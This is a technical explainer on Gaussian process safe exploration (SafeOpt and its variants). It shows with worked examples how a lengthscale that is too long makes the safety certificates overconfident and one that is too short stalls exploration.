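# Wrong lengthscales in Gaussian process safe exploration: overconfidence, stalled exploration and lengthscale shrinking

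## How a Gaussian process decides that an untried input is safe

Safe exploration means learning about a system by experiment when some experiments could damage it. For example, the best controller settings for a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, depend on details of the machine that nobody has modelled, so engineers have to find them through test flights, and bad settings crash it. Doctors face the same problem when they adjust an electrical implant, because bad settings could harm the patient. A common approach fits a Gaussian process (GP), a probabilistic model of an unknown function, to the results so far, and allows a new experiment only if the model predicts with high confidence that the outcome will be above a limit. How far a new experiment can be from past ones depends on the lengthscale, the distance over which the model assumes that the function changes little, which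 people usually have to guess.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned a commercial drone in this way. Its position controller had two gains. One set how strongly the drone reacted to its distance from the target, and the other set how strongly it damped its speed. In each experiment the drone had five seconds to move one metre, and the researchers computed a score from its errors and its control effort. They laid a grid of 10,000 gain combinations over a range that deliberately included some certain to cause a crash, and they started from one combination that flew badly but stably. They required every combination they tried to score no lower than a fixed safety threshold. The score can be used to judge safety because an unstable flight, given long enough, scores far worse than a stable one. The threshold had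 to be below the starting combination's score, because otherwise the method could never have certified a neighbouring combination as safe.

The safety of an input x (here the pair of gains) depends on an unknown function f and a threshold h. Trial t returns a noisy measurement yₜ = f(xₜ) + noise, and f(xₜ) ≥ h must hold at every trial. Safety and performance can be different functions. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, point out that a high-gain controller can track its target closely on average and still overshoot, so they modelled each safety constraint separately. One constraint might be the smallest distance to an obstacle during a flight. The explanation here uses a single f because the reasoning is the same for every constraint.

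Bayesian optimization uses a probabilistic model to choose which expensive experiments to run. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) reviewed 110 studies on real hardware in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*. They describe the method as established in control and robotics, and credit the quadrotor work with introducing its safe variant to those fields.

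### The model and its lengthscale

A GP treats the values of f at any finite set of inputs as jointly Gaussian random variables. Before any data arrive, their mean is zero, and a function called the kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. Two kernels recur throughout the literature. With r for the distance between x and x′ and ℓ for the lengthscale, the squared exponential kernel is

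k(x, x′) = exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

and the Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter ν = 3/2, which the quadrotor experiment used, is

k(x, x′) = (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ).

Both kernels equal 1 at distance zero and fall towards 0 as the inputs move apart, and ℓ sets how fast they fall. At a distance of one lengthscale, the squared exponential kernel gives a correlation of 0.61 and the Matérn 3/2 kernel 0.48; at three lengthscales, both are below 0.04. The squared exponential kernel describes infinitely differentiable functions. The Matérn 3/2 kernel describes rougher ones, and as ν grows, the Matérn family approaches the squared exponential. In practice, the kernel is multiplied by the prior variance κ², which sets how large the values of f are likely to be. Each input dimension can also have its own lengthscale. For the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues set ℓ to 0.05 for both gains, on a range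 0.7 wide, because they judged that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 leads to very different performance.

After t measurements the model's prediction at an input x is again Gaussian, with posterior mean and variance

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(x).

Here yₜ is the column of the t measured values, and kₜ(x) is the column of kernel values between x and each of the t inputs already tried (the raised ᵀ turns a column into a row). Kₜ is the t × t table of kernel values among those tried inputs, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the variance of the measurement noise. The mean is a weighted sum of the measured values, with weights that depend on the kernel. The variance starts from its prior value k(x, x) and drops by an amount that is large when x is close to inputs already tried, relative to the lengthscale. The variance does not depend on the measured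 values, so a run of surprising measurements shifts μ without changing σ.

Suppose κ = 1, the threshold is 0, and a single noise-free measurement at x₁ returned the value 2. At an input whose correlation with x₁ is c, the formulas reduce to μ = 2c and σ = √(1 − c²). Let an input count as safe if μ − 2σ is at least 0. With the squared exponential kernel, an input half a lengthscale from x₁ has μ = 1.76 and σ = 0.47, so its lower bound is 0.82 and it counts as safe. A full lengthscale away, μ = 1.21 and σ = 0.80, so the lower bound is −0.38 and the input does not count as safe, even though its predicted mean is well above the threshold. The certified radius, the distance from a measured input within which the model declares other inputs safe, is 0.83ℓ here. With the Matérn 3/2 kernel it is 0.62ℓ. With either kernel, the radius is proportional to the assumed lengthscale, and the calculation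 uses no information about f except the one measured value.

### From a prediction to a guaranteed interval

The multiplier 2 in this example was arbitrary. To guarantee safety, the interval μ ± βσ must contain f at all inputs and after all trials simultaneously, so the confidence multiplier β must account for how complicated f can be.

The usual measure of a function's complexity is its RKHS norm. Each kernel k has a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of sums of kernel bumps, f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + …, and limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is the total of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j. A function that changes sharply over distances short compared with the lengthscale ℓ has a large norm. If the norm of f is at most B and the kernel has prior variance 1, the values of f at two inputs x and x′ differ by at most B√(2 − 2k(x, x′)). For the squared exponential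 kernel, this bound is at most Br/ℓ, where r is the distance between the inputs. The slope of f is therefore at most B/ℓ, so the same B allows steeper functions when ℓ is shorter.

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved the form of β on which most later analyses of safe exploration rest:

βₜ = B + R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

With this multiplier, |f(x) − μₜ₋₁(x)| ≤ βₜσₜ₋₁(x) holds for all inputs and all rounds together with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user picks δ. The proof splits the model's error into two parts, and the two terms of β correspond to them. The norm bound B covers the error that would remain even with perfect measurements, because the model has data at only a few inputs. The second term covers the noise. R limits its size: the noise must have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. (For the proof,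 the λ in the posterior formulas is not the noise variance but a number just above 1, namely 1 + 2/T for T planned rounds.)

The third ingredient, γ, is the most information about f that a given number of measurements can provide. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) brought it into the analysis of GP optimization. The information gain from t inputs with kernel table K is ½ ln det(I + K/λ), and γₜ is the maximum over all choices of t inputs. For 30 measurements with noise variance 0.01, the gain is ½ ln 3001, or about 4, if the kernel treats the 30 values as perfectly correlated, and 15 ln 101, or about 69, if it treats them as unrelated. A shorter lengthscale moves the model towards unrelated values, which raises γ and therefore β. For a fixed lengthscale, γ grows slowly. In d dimensions, the paper bounds it after T rounds by a multiple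 of (ln T)^(d+1) for the squared exponential kernel, and by T raised to a power below 1, times a logarithm, for Matérn kernels with ν above 1.

The probability 1 − δ is over the measurement noise. The function f is fixed but unknown, and the bound holds for any f within the norm limit. The bound does not assume that f was drawn from a GP. Random draws from a GP are rougher than the functions in its RKHS and almost surely have infinite norm, so the GP is used here only to compute μ and σ.

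The result requires the right kernel, including its lengthscale. Chowdhury and Gopalan take k, B and R as known. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, note that picking the right family of kernels is not enough, because a function can lie in the RKHS of one squared exponential kernel and outside that of another with a different lengthscale. If the model uses the second kernel, no finite B makes the interval valid.

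Srinivas and colleagues had earlier proved a much looser formula for β than the 2017 one, β² = 2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ). For γ = 10, round 30, δ = 0.01 and noise of size 1, it gives more than 1,200 standard deviations, while the 2017 formula gives B + 5.6. Even the newer value is often too cautious to permit any exploration, and B is hard to know. Every implementation of the safe algorithms that Fiedler and colleagues knew of replaced β with a rule of thumb, commonly a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. Such a constant can be badly wrong even when the lengthscale is right. Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions of norm 10, for which the theory requires a β above 10, and gave the GP the same kernel and lengthscale that had produced the functions. With β = 2, the interval failed to contain the whole function in an average of 2,727 out of 10,000 data sets. A safe exploration algorithm tried an unsafe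 input in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one such function.

### Optimizing with the interval: GP-UCB and regret

The confidence interval first served plain optimization, with no safety rule. GP-UCB, the algorithm of Srinivas and colleagues, tries in each round the input with the highest upper bound,

xₜ = the x that maximizes μₜ₋₁(x) + βₜσₜ₋₁(x).

A high upper bound can come from a high mean or a wide interval, so the rule both uses good inputs and explores unknown ones. Researchers judge such algorithms by their regret. The regret of round t is f(x*) − f(xₜ), where x* is the best input, and the cumulative regret R_T is the sum over T rounds. An algorithm is no-regret if the average R_T/T tends to zero. When the intervals are valid, the regret of any round of GP-UCB is at most 2βₜσₜ₋₁(xₜ). A trial can therefore have a large regret only where the interval was wide, and such a trial gives the model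 new information. Summing over rounds, Chowdhury and Gopalan obtained a cumulative regret of order √T(B√γ_T + γ_T). For the squared exponential kernel this grows more slowly than T, so the algorithm is no-regret.

Regret does not give danger any special weight. A crash adds one finite term to the sum, and its effect on the average shrinks to zero as T grows. On the quadrotor's grid, an ordinary regret-minimizing algorithm would have started with the gains (0.1, 0.1), where the model was least certain, and those gains make the drone unstable. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) ran GP-UCB on film ratings, with the average rating as the safety threshold. The safe starting point was *Return of the Jedi*, which one user had given the top rating, and the algorithm's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below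 the threshold.

### SafeOpt

Sui and colleagues proposed SafeOpt to remedy this. It works on a finite set of candidate inputs and also needs a Lipschitz constant L for f, which means that the values of f at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them.

1. The user supplies an initial safe set, at least one input that is safe beyond doubt.
2. In each round the algorithm computes μ ± βσ for the inputs and intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones for the same input, so that an interval can narrow but never widen. Its two ends are the lower and upper bound on f.
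3. It extends the certified safe set. An input x′ joins if some already certified x satisfies lower(x) − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h. Even if f starts from its worst plausible value at x and drops as steeply as L permits all the way to x′, it is still above the threshold there.
4. It lists the possible maximizers, the certified inputs whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the certified safe set. All others have lost the contest already.
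5. It lists the possible expanders, the certified inputs where a measurement as high as the upper bound would certify at least one new input.
6. It tries the input with the widest interval among the possible maximizers and expanders, updates the GP and returns to step 2.

With a threshold of 0, a lower bound of 1.2 and L = 4, step 3 certifies every input within a distance of 0.3. Without step 5, the search tends to stall. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a version of GP-UCB that they confined to the certified safe set. In some runs, that version never tried the inputs that could have enlarged the set, which lay at its edge and scored only just above the threshold, and it got stuck at a local optimum.

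Many users drop the Lipschitz constant L, an option that Sui and colleagues mention. Berkenkamp and colleagues left it out of their quadrotor algorithm because it was one more number to tune. In this variant an input counts as safe as soon as its own lower bound, μ − βσ, is at or above the threshold, as in the worked example above. To find the expanders, the algorithm adds an imaginary measurement at the upper bound of a certified input, recomputes the GP and counts the inputs that would become safe. In 30 experiments on the drone with β = 2, the algorithm found gains that gave a fast and smooth response and never tried a combination below the threshold. The variant has been especially popular in robotics, and its rule is still in use. The algorithm in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), for example, starts from a known safe set and samples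 only where the lower bound of every safety function exceeds its threshold.

### What the theorem promises

Sui and colleagues proved that the original SafeOpt is safe and converges. They assumed that f has a slope of at most L and an RKHS norm within the known bound, that the noise is bounded and has mean zero whatever happened before, and that the initial safe set is nonempty and contains only safe inputs. They set β from the norm bound and the information gain, using the looser formula. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, both guarantees hold: every input the algorithm tries satisfies f(xₜ) ≥ h, and from some round t* onwards, the value of f at the certified input with the highest lower bound is within ε of the best value that is safely reachable.

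"Safely reachable" is a real restriction. Suppose one knew f to within ε on the initial safe set. The slope bound would then certify some neighbours, knowledge of those would certify more, and so on until nothing new joined. The theorem compares SafeOpt with the best input in that final set. A better input in a safe region that unsafe inputs cut off from the start stays out of reach, as it must for any method that refuses to gamble. The round t* is the first t for which

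t / (βₜ² γₜ) ≥ C(N + 1) / ε²,

where N is the number of inputs that would be reachable with perfect knowledge of f and C depends only on the noise variance. Halving the tolerated error ε quadruples the right-hand side, and a larger β or γ delays convergence further.

Berkenkamp and colleagues showed that the variant without L is still safe with probability at least 1 − δ, because safety requires only valid intervals. The variant has no guarantee of exploring the whole reachable set, which they describe as difficult to prove. It also doesn't intersect the intervals as in step 2, so an input certified as safe in one round can lose that certification in the next.

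In the original algorithm, the lengthscale shapes the intervals at inputs that are already certified, and L governs the step from there to a new input. In the variant, the lengthscale governs that step too, with no second assumption as a safeguard. The protection from L depends on how L is estimated. In their synthetic tests, Sui and colleagues estimated it from the gradients of random functions drawn from the GP. This was legitimate because the test functions came from the same GP, but on a real system, an L estimated this way would inherit any error in the lengthscale.

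## What happens when the assumed lengthscale is too long

If the assumed lengthscale is longer than the true one, the model certifies inputs as safe too far from its measurements, including some where the true function is below the threshold. The user gets no warning, because the interval at those inputs is narrow and lies above the threshold. Stenger and colleagues note that safety depends heavily on the GP's hyperparameters, such as the lengthscale, prior variance and noise variance. In the simplest case, with a single measurement, one can calculate how far an error in the lengthscale moves the edge of the certified safe set.

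### How far one measurement certifies

The earlier example, in which a noise-free measurement returned 2, extends to any value y above 0. With the squared exponential kernel, prior variance 1, and a prior mean and threshold of 0, an input at distance r has the correlation c = exp(−r²/2ℓ²) with the measured one and counts as safe if

yc ≥ β√(1 − c²).

Both sides are positive, so one can square them and collect the terms in c, which gives c² ≥ β²/(y² + β²). Since c² = exp(−r²/ℓ²), taking logarithms gives the certified radius:

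r = ℓ √ln(1 + y²/β²).

With y = 1 and β = 2, the radius is 0.472ℓ. A higher measured value widens it slowly and a larger β narrows it, but the radius is always proportional to the lengthscale, so a lengthscale five times too long gives a radius five times too large. Noise changes only the factor in front of ℓ, and a noise variance of 0.01 lowers that factor from 0.472 to 0.460. For the Matérn 3/2 kernel without noise, the factor is 0.317.

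With several input dimensions, the certified region around the measurement is an ellipsoid whose half-width along each axis is 0.472 times the lengthscale for that axis. A lengthscale that is too long therefore stretches the region only along its own axis. If both lengthscales in a two-dimensional problem are five times too long, the certified area is 25 times too large.

When y is small compared with β, the radius is close to ℓy/β. Assuming a slope of at most β/ℓ would give the same distance. This limit has the same form as the slope bound B/ℓ from the norm, with β in place of B. Someone who sets β = 2 and ℓ = 1 is in effect assuming that the safety function falls by no more than about 2 per unit of distance.

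### A worked example

Let the true safety function be

f(x) = 1.487 k(x, 0) − 1.5 k(x, 0.3),

where k is the squared exponential kernel with lengthscale 0.2. This is a positive bump centred at 0 and a negative one centred at 0.3. The function has f(0) = 1, crosses zero at x = 0.149 and has f(0.3) = −1.02. Everything to the right of the crossing is unsafe and everything to the left is safe.

The squared norm of f under the true lengthscale is 1.487² + 1.5² − 2 × 1.487 × 1.5 × k(0, 0.3), or 3.01, so the norm is 1.74. With noise-free measurements, the noise term in β disappears, and the error of the posterior mean is at most 1.74σ. The confidence bounds with β = 2 are therefore valid under the true lengthscale, and any failure with β = 2 is due to the wrong lengthscale.

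Suppose the algorithm has measured f(0) = 1. With the true lengthscale of 0.2, it certifies every input within 0.094 of 0 as safe, and f is still 0.45 at the right end of that interval. With a lengthscale of 1, it certifies every input within 0.472, and about a third of that interval is unsafe. At x = 0.3, for example, the model gives a mean of 0.956 and a standard deviation of 0.293, so the lower bound is 0.37 and the algorithm treats the input as safe. The true value is 6.7 standard deviations below the mean.

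| x | True f(x) | Interval with ℓ = 0.2 | Interval with ℓ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | −0.06 to 1.82 | 0.80 to 1.19 |
| 0.2 | −0.42 | −0.98 to 2.20 | 0.58 to 1.38 |
| 0.3 | −1.02 | −1.57 to 2.22 | 0.37 to 1.54 |
| 0.4 | −1.12 | −1.85 to 2.12 | 0.15 to 1.69 |

The intervals for ℓ = 1 are wrong even at x = 0.1, where f is still safe. At a small distance r from a measurement, σ is roughly r/ℓ, so a lengthscale five times too long makes the interval about five times too narrow. Far from the data, both models return to the prior standard deviation of 1, and the difference disappears. The relative error in the interval's width is therefore largest close to the data, where a safe algorithm chooses its next input.

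*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2022) opens with a plot of the same failure. It shows an unknown function, a few measurements and a shaded band for the estimated error. Because the lengthscale is high and the prior variance low, the band widens too slowly between measurements, and most of the function in the regions without data lies outside it. The paper then derives wider bounds that allow for an uncertain lengthscale. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports that in antenna tuning, a longer lengthscale led to more exploration and, because the safe region was wider, to a greater risk of choosing unsafe settings.

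In the worked example, the first step stays safe as long as the assumed lengthscale is below 0.315, about 1.6 times the true value. This margin is lucky, because a function that falls faster leaves less room for error. Among all functions with f(0) = 1 and a norm of 2 under the true lengthscale, the one that falls fastest reaches zero at a distance of 0.107. For that function, an assumed lengthscale of 0.23, only 15 per cent too long, is enough for unsafe inputs to be certified as safe.

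### A second measurement can make it worse

After one measurement with ℓ = 1, SafeOpt without the Lipschitz constant L would next try one of the two edges of the certified safe set, at −0.472 and 0.472, because the model is least certain there. At the right edge, f is −0.94.

If the algorithm picks the left edge, the trial is safe and returns 0.09. The predicted value there was 0.89, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The result is 1.8 standard deviations low, so it falls inside the interval, and a check for surprises at two standard deviations would not flag it. But the observed values now rise from 0.09 at −0.472 to 1 at 0, and since the model assumes that f changes slowly, it extrapolates the rise to the right. At x = 0.3, the mean increases from 0.96 to 1.41 and the standard deviation falls from 0.29 to 0.15. The lower bound there is now 1.11, while the true value is 16 standard deviations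 below the mean. The right edge of the certified safe set moves from 0.472 to 1.06.

A safe and accurate measurement has therefore made the model more confident at inputs where the added confidence is unjustified. The interval at 0.3 would have narrowed by the same amount whatever value the second measurement returned.

More data from the same side may not help either, since a function can be smooth where the algorithm has measured it and steep elsewhere. Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne (2024), in *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters*, warn of this risk when the lengthscale is estimated from the data collected so far. Their example is a function from Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, that is almost a straight line except for one bump. Measurements on the straight part make long lengthscales look right, and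 the resulting intervals miss the bump. Both papers are about ordinary optimization, where the algorithm could miss the maximum as a result. In safe exploration the missed feature could be a drop below the threshold, and the algorithm can't search for it because it only takes measurements where its model already predicts that the function is safe.

### Why the interval fails: the function is no longer in the space

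The interval's guarantee requires f to have norm at most B in the RKHS of the kernel that the model uses. Changing the lengthscale changes this space.

One can think of f as a mixture of waves of different frequencies. If F(ω) is the amount of frequency ω in f, and S(ω) is the amount of that frequency in the kernel (its spectral density), then the squared norm of f is, up to a constant, the integral of |F(ω)|²/S(ω). The rarer a frequency is in the kernel, the more a wave of that frequency adds to the squared norm. For the squared exponential kernel in one dimension, S(ω) is proportional to ℓ exp(−ℓ²ω²/2), so a longer lengthscale makes high-frequency waves add much more. For example, a wave that goes from crest to trough over a distance of 0.3 adds about 10²² times as much under a lengthscale of 1 as under a lengthscale of 0.2.

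Zhang and Zhao (2011), in *On the Inclusion Relation of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, give a general test for whether one RKHS contains another. For kernels that depend only on x − x′ and have a spectral density that is positive everywhere, the RKHS of a kernel K lies inside that of a kernel G exactly when the ratio of K's spectral density to G's is bounded over all frequencies. For two squared exponential kernels with different lengthscales, the ratio of the longer one's spectral density to the shorter one's is bounded, but the inverse ratio grows without limit. Every function in the RKHS of the longer lengthscale is therefore also in that of the shorter one, but some functions in the shorter one's RKHS are missing from the longer one's.

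Because of this nesting, f stays in the space if the user shortens the lengthscale, but may fall outside it if the user lengthens the lengthscale, and then the guarantee no longer applies. Shortening the lengthscale increases the norm of f by at most a known factor (Bull's inequality, on which the algorithms that shrink the lengthscale rely). This is also why Ziomek and colleagues call only lengthscales at or below the optimal value ℓ* well-specified, provided that the norm bound is large enough and rises as the lengthscale shortens.

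In the worked example, the norm of f is 1.74 under the true lengthscale of 0.2, 2.23 under 0.25 and 3.99 under 0.28. At 0.283 (√2 times the true lengthscale) and above, the integral diverges and f has no finite norm. With B = 2, the guarantee covers this function only up to a lengthscale of 0.234. Between 0.234 and 0.315, the guarantee no longer holds, but the first step happens to cause no violation. A run without violations is therefore weak evidence that the lengthscale was right.

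### Squared exponential and Matérn kernels fail differently

With a Matérn kernel, f can't drop out of the space in this way. *Interpolation and Learning with Scale Dependent Kernels* (Pagliana, Rudi and colleagues, 2020) points out that, for a fixed smoothness ν, the Matérn spaces for all lengthscales contain the same functions. These functions form a Sobolev space, the set of functions with a certain number of square-integrable derivatives. A function's norm still depends on the lengthscale.

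This is again because of the spectral density, which for a Matérn kernel falls off as a power of the frequency instead of exponentially. The power does not depend on ℓ, so the ratio of the densities for two lengthscales stays between two positive constants. For the same wave as before, the penalty grows by a factor of only 47 under Matérn 3/2, compared with 10²² under the squared exponential kernel.

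Zhang and Zhao's test shows that making the lengthscale of a Matérn kernel m times as long raises the norm of a function by at most a factor of m^ν. For the exponential kernel (ν = 1/2), the roughest commonly used Matérn kernel, this agrees with the factor they state, which is √5, or about 2.2, for a lengthscale five times as long. For the same lengthscale increase, the limit is 11 for ν = 3/2 and 56 for ν = 5/2. The limit grows without bound as ν increases and the kernel approaches the squared exponential.

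Under the Matérn 3/2 kernel, the example function's norm is 1.77 with a lengthscale of 0.2 and 7.67 with a lengthscale of 1, so β = 2 is still far too small when ℓ = 1. At x = 0.3, the mean is 0.904, the standard deviation is 0.428 and the lower bound is 0.05, so the model certifies the input, but only barely. The true value is 4.5 standard deviations below the mean instead of 6.7.

This is a reason to prefer a Matérn kernel when the lengthscale is in doubt, though it gives only partial protection. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) provides some supporting evidence. On a simple polynomial system, the intervals of the squared exponential family covered only about 34 per cent of the true values, against 74.5 per cent for Matérn 5/2. The Matérn model had the larger prediction error, so its better coverage came from wider intervals. This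 was a single benchmark that compared whole kernels, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap came from the lengthscale.

### When a larger confidence multiplier can compensate

Raising β widens intervals that are too narrow, since β multiplies σ. With a Matérn kernel this repair works in principle, because the function still has a finite norm under the longer lengthscale, and any β at least as large as that norm is valid for noise-free data. In the example, raising β to 7.67 almost exactly offsets the error from assuming ℓ = 1. The certified radius is then 0.078, which is safe, compared with 0.072 for the true lengthscale with β equal to the norm of 1.77.

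It is hard to know which β to use because the right value depends on the model's lengthscale. The values 1.77 and 7.67 belong to the same function under different lengthscales. A user who believes that ℓ = 1 is correct has no reason to pick 7.67, and a fixed rule such as β = 2 doesn't depend on the lengthscale. The information gain doesn't help either, because it falls as the lengthscale grows, so the noise term in the formula for β shrinks just when the norm term should grow.

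With the squared exponential kernel, a larger β can compensate for too long a lengthscale only while f has a finite norm. A β of 2.23 is enough at a lengthscale of 0.25, but 3.99 is needed at 0.28. From 0.283 onwards, f has no finite norm, so β cannot be set from a norm bound.

The scaled error of a new noise-free measurement is the model's error there divided by the σ the model had predicted for that point. If f is in the RKHS, the squared scaled errors over a whole run add up to at most the squared norm of f, so no single error can exceed the norm times σ. This bound is lost if f is outside the RKHS, because the sum then grows without limit as the measurements fill the range. A multiplier β that covers f for one set of data may then fail for the next. In the example with ℓ = 1, β = 7.2 would be enough to contain the whole function after the measurement at 0, but β must be above 16 once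 the harmless measurement at −0.472 is added.

### Why the variant without a Lipschitz constant is more exposed

The example function shows how much protection L gives in the original SafeOpt. Suppose the user knows that the function's steepest slope is just under 8.5 and sets L = 8.5. After the measurement at 0, the algorithm certifies inputs up to a distance of 1/8.5, or 0.118. This distance is safe and doesn't depend on the lengthscale, because the lower bound at a noise-free measured input equals the measured value. The variant without L goes straight to 0.472.

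Even with a correct L, the original algorithm can still certify unsafe inputs. Its expansion rule, as Berkenkamp and colleagues state it for several constraints, lets it step outwards from any certified input, measured or not. At an unmeasured input, the lower bound comes from the GP. Suppose ℓ = 1 and the algorithm next measures the left edge of its certified safe set, at −0.118, where f is 1.08. At the right edge, which it hasn't measured, the GP's lower bound is now 0.87, but f is only 0.26. With a slope of 8.5, the bound of 0.87 lets the algorithm certify inputs up to 0.220, well past the crossing at 0.149.

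L still helps because it limits each step. The certified safe set grows in stages, which gives measurements near the edge more chances to correct the model. If the algorithm had measured the right edge instead of the left, it would have found 0.26 and extended the set only to 0.148, just short of the crossing. The variant's first step already reaches inputs where f is far below the threshold, so the measurement that could correct the model is itself the unsafe trial.

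Deriving L from the wrong model removes this protection. With B = 2 and ℓ = 1, the user would set L = 2, and the algorithm would certify inputs up to a distance of 0.5, further than it would without L.

### Prior variance and prior mean

The prior variance κ² can hide an error in the lengthscale or add to it. With a noise-free measurement, multiplying the kernel by κ² leaves the posterior mean unchanged and multiplies σ by κ. The certified radius becomes

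r = ℓ √ln(1 + y²/(β²κ²)),

so κ has the same effect as β. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore fix the prior variance at 1 in their analysis and let the norm bound B absorb the scale. For the example with ℓ = 1, halving κ to 0.5 increases the certified radius from 0.472 to 0.833. To bring the radius back to the 0.094 of the true lengthscale, one would need κ = 5.3.

A long lengthscale and a small prior variance thus both amount to assuming that f is flatter than it is, and the picture of Capone and colleagues combines the two errors. In their quadrotor work, Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend a large prior variance and short lengthscales when the right values are hard to find. But a large prior variance does not help if the squared exponential kernel's space excludes f. It divides the norm of every function by κ, which leaves the norm of f infinite.

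The prior mean is the value to which predictions return far from the data. With a prior mean of m, the posterior mean after one noise-free measurement y is m + (y − m)c, where c is the correlation with the measured input. A pessimistic m does little to prevent overconfidence near the data. In the example with ℓ = 1, lowering the prior mean from 0 to −1 reduces the certified radius only from 0.472 to 0.431, and x = 0.3 still counts as safe, with a lower bound of 0.33. The long lengthscale makes the correlation at x = 0.3 equal to 0.956, so the measured value almost entirely outweighs the prior mean. With the true lengthscale, the correlation is 0.325, and the same pessimistic prior would put the predicted mean at −0.35, below the threshold even before any allowance for uncertainty.

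An optimistic prior mean is more dangerous. Raising m to 1 increases the radius only modestly, to 0.536. But if the prior mean is more than βκ above the threshold, the lower bound far from the data is also above the threshold, and the model certifies inputs arbitrarily far from any measurement. No lengthscale prevents this, because a shorter one only makes the predictions return to the prior mean closer to the data.

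## What happens when the assumed lengthscale is too short

If the assumed lengthscale is too short, the model's confidence intervals are wide except close to its measurements. In ordinary optimization this leads to too much exploration, because GP-UCB favors inputs with wide intervals. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) noted that scaling the hyperparameters past their true values causes additional exploration and larger regret. A safe algorithm instead explores too little, because it must not try an input whose interval reaches below the safety threshold. Wide intervals therefore keep it close to where it started, so it usually stays safe but learns very slowly.

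### How many trials it takes to cross a flat region

With β = 2, a noise-free measurement of 1 has a certified radius of 0.472ℓ, as before, which is 0.094 for a lengthscale of 0.2 and 0.024 for a lengthscale of 0.05.

Suppose the safety function is flat, so that every measurement on an interval of length 1 is 1, and the algorithm starts at the left end. Each trial at the edge of the certified safe set moves the edge one radius to the right. Crossing the interval takes about 11 trials with a lengthscale of 0.2 and about 42 with a lengthscale of 0.05.

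This count is rough because it uses only the newest measurement, and older ones also move the edge outward. After two measurements one radius apart, the edge is 0.60ℓ beyond the newer one instead of 0.47ℓ, and later steps are around 0.7ℓ. The counts fall to fewer than 10 for the longer lengthscale and just under 30 for the shorter one, which still needs three to four times as many trials. On a function that isn't flat, lower readings shorten the steps again. A reading of 0.5 gives about half the radius of a reading of 1.

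The flat readings don't speed up the later steps, because σ does not depend on the measured values when the hyperparameters are fixed. Stenger and colleagues report that many applications of safe Bayesian optimization keep them fixed, and in those applications a lengthscale that starts too short stays too short for the whole run.

The number of extra measurements needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. In d dimensions, the volume that one measurement certifies is proportional to ℓ^d, so a lengthscale four times shorter needs about 4^d times as many measurements to cover the same region. For a unit square, dividing the total area by the area that one measurement certifies gives 36 measurements at a lengthscale of 0.2 and 571 at 0.05. For a unit cube, the figures are 284 and more than 18,000. These figures ignore overlap, which is considerable because each new trial has to lie inside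 the region that earlier trials certified. If the lengthscale is four times too short along only one axis, four times as many measurements are needed, whatever the dimension.

Berkenkamp and colleagues deliberately accepted some of this inefficiency when they tuned a second, nonlinear controller for their quadrotor. They expected its performance to vary less smoothly than the linear controller's, so they chose cautious settings, including lengthscales of 0.05. They reported that these settings were conservative for the real drone and that the experiment needed more evaluations.

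### When exploration stops completely

Because SafeOpt chooses from a grid of inputs, a short lengthscale can stop exploration entirely. Suppose the grid spacing is 0.01 and the lengthscale is 0.02. A measured value of 1 then certifies only inputs within 0.0094 of the measured point, but the nearest untried input is 0.01 away, so SafeOpt never certifies it. Repeating the noise-free measurement adds no information, so exploration stops after one trial, even if the function is safe everywhere.

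Whether exploration can begin depends on small details of the setup. With a lengthscale of 0.022, the radius is 0.0104 and exploration can begin. It can also begin at 0.02 if the user supplies two adjacent safe inputs instead of one, since two readings of 1 together certify the next grid point. But if the reading at the first input is 0.2 instead of 1, the algorithm stalls on this grid at any lengthscale up to about 0.1. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* warns that with a poorly chosen initial set and a conservative confidence multiplier, the algorithm may never leave the region where it began, and will then converge to the best input there.

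These stalls affect the variant of SafeOpt that doesn't use the Lipschitz constant L. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), which also drops L, states that new samples can extend the safe set much as a Lipschitz rule would, given the right kernel hyperparameters, such as the lengthscale. In the original algorithm, the distance that a noise-free reading certifies as safe depends on L, not the lengthscale. But if the user derives L from the kernel, a shorter lengthscale gives a larger L, which shortens that distance.

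### A rigorous confidence multiplier shrinks the radius again

So far β has been fixed at 2, but a β that comes with a guarantee rises as the lengthscale falls, because both the information gain and the norm bound B increase. In the bounds of Ziomek and colleagues, the information gain for the squared exponential kernel grows roughly as ℓ to the power −d. They also multiply B by (ℓ0/ℓ)^(d/2) when the lengthscale falls from ℓ0 to ℓ. In one dimension, B therefore doubles when the lengthscale falls from 0.2 to 0.05.

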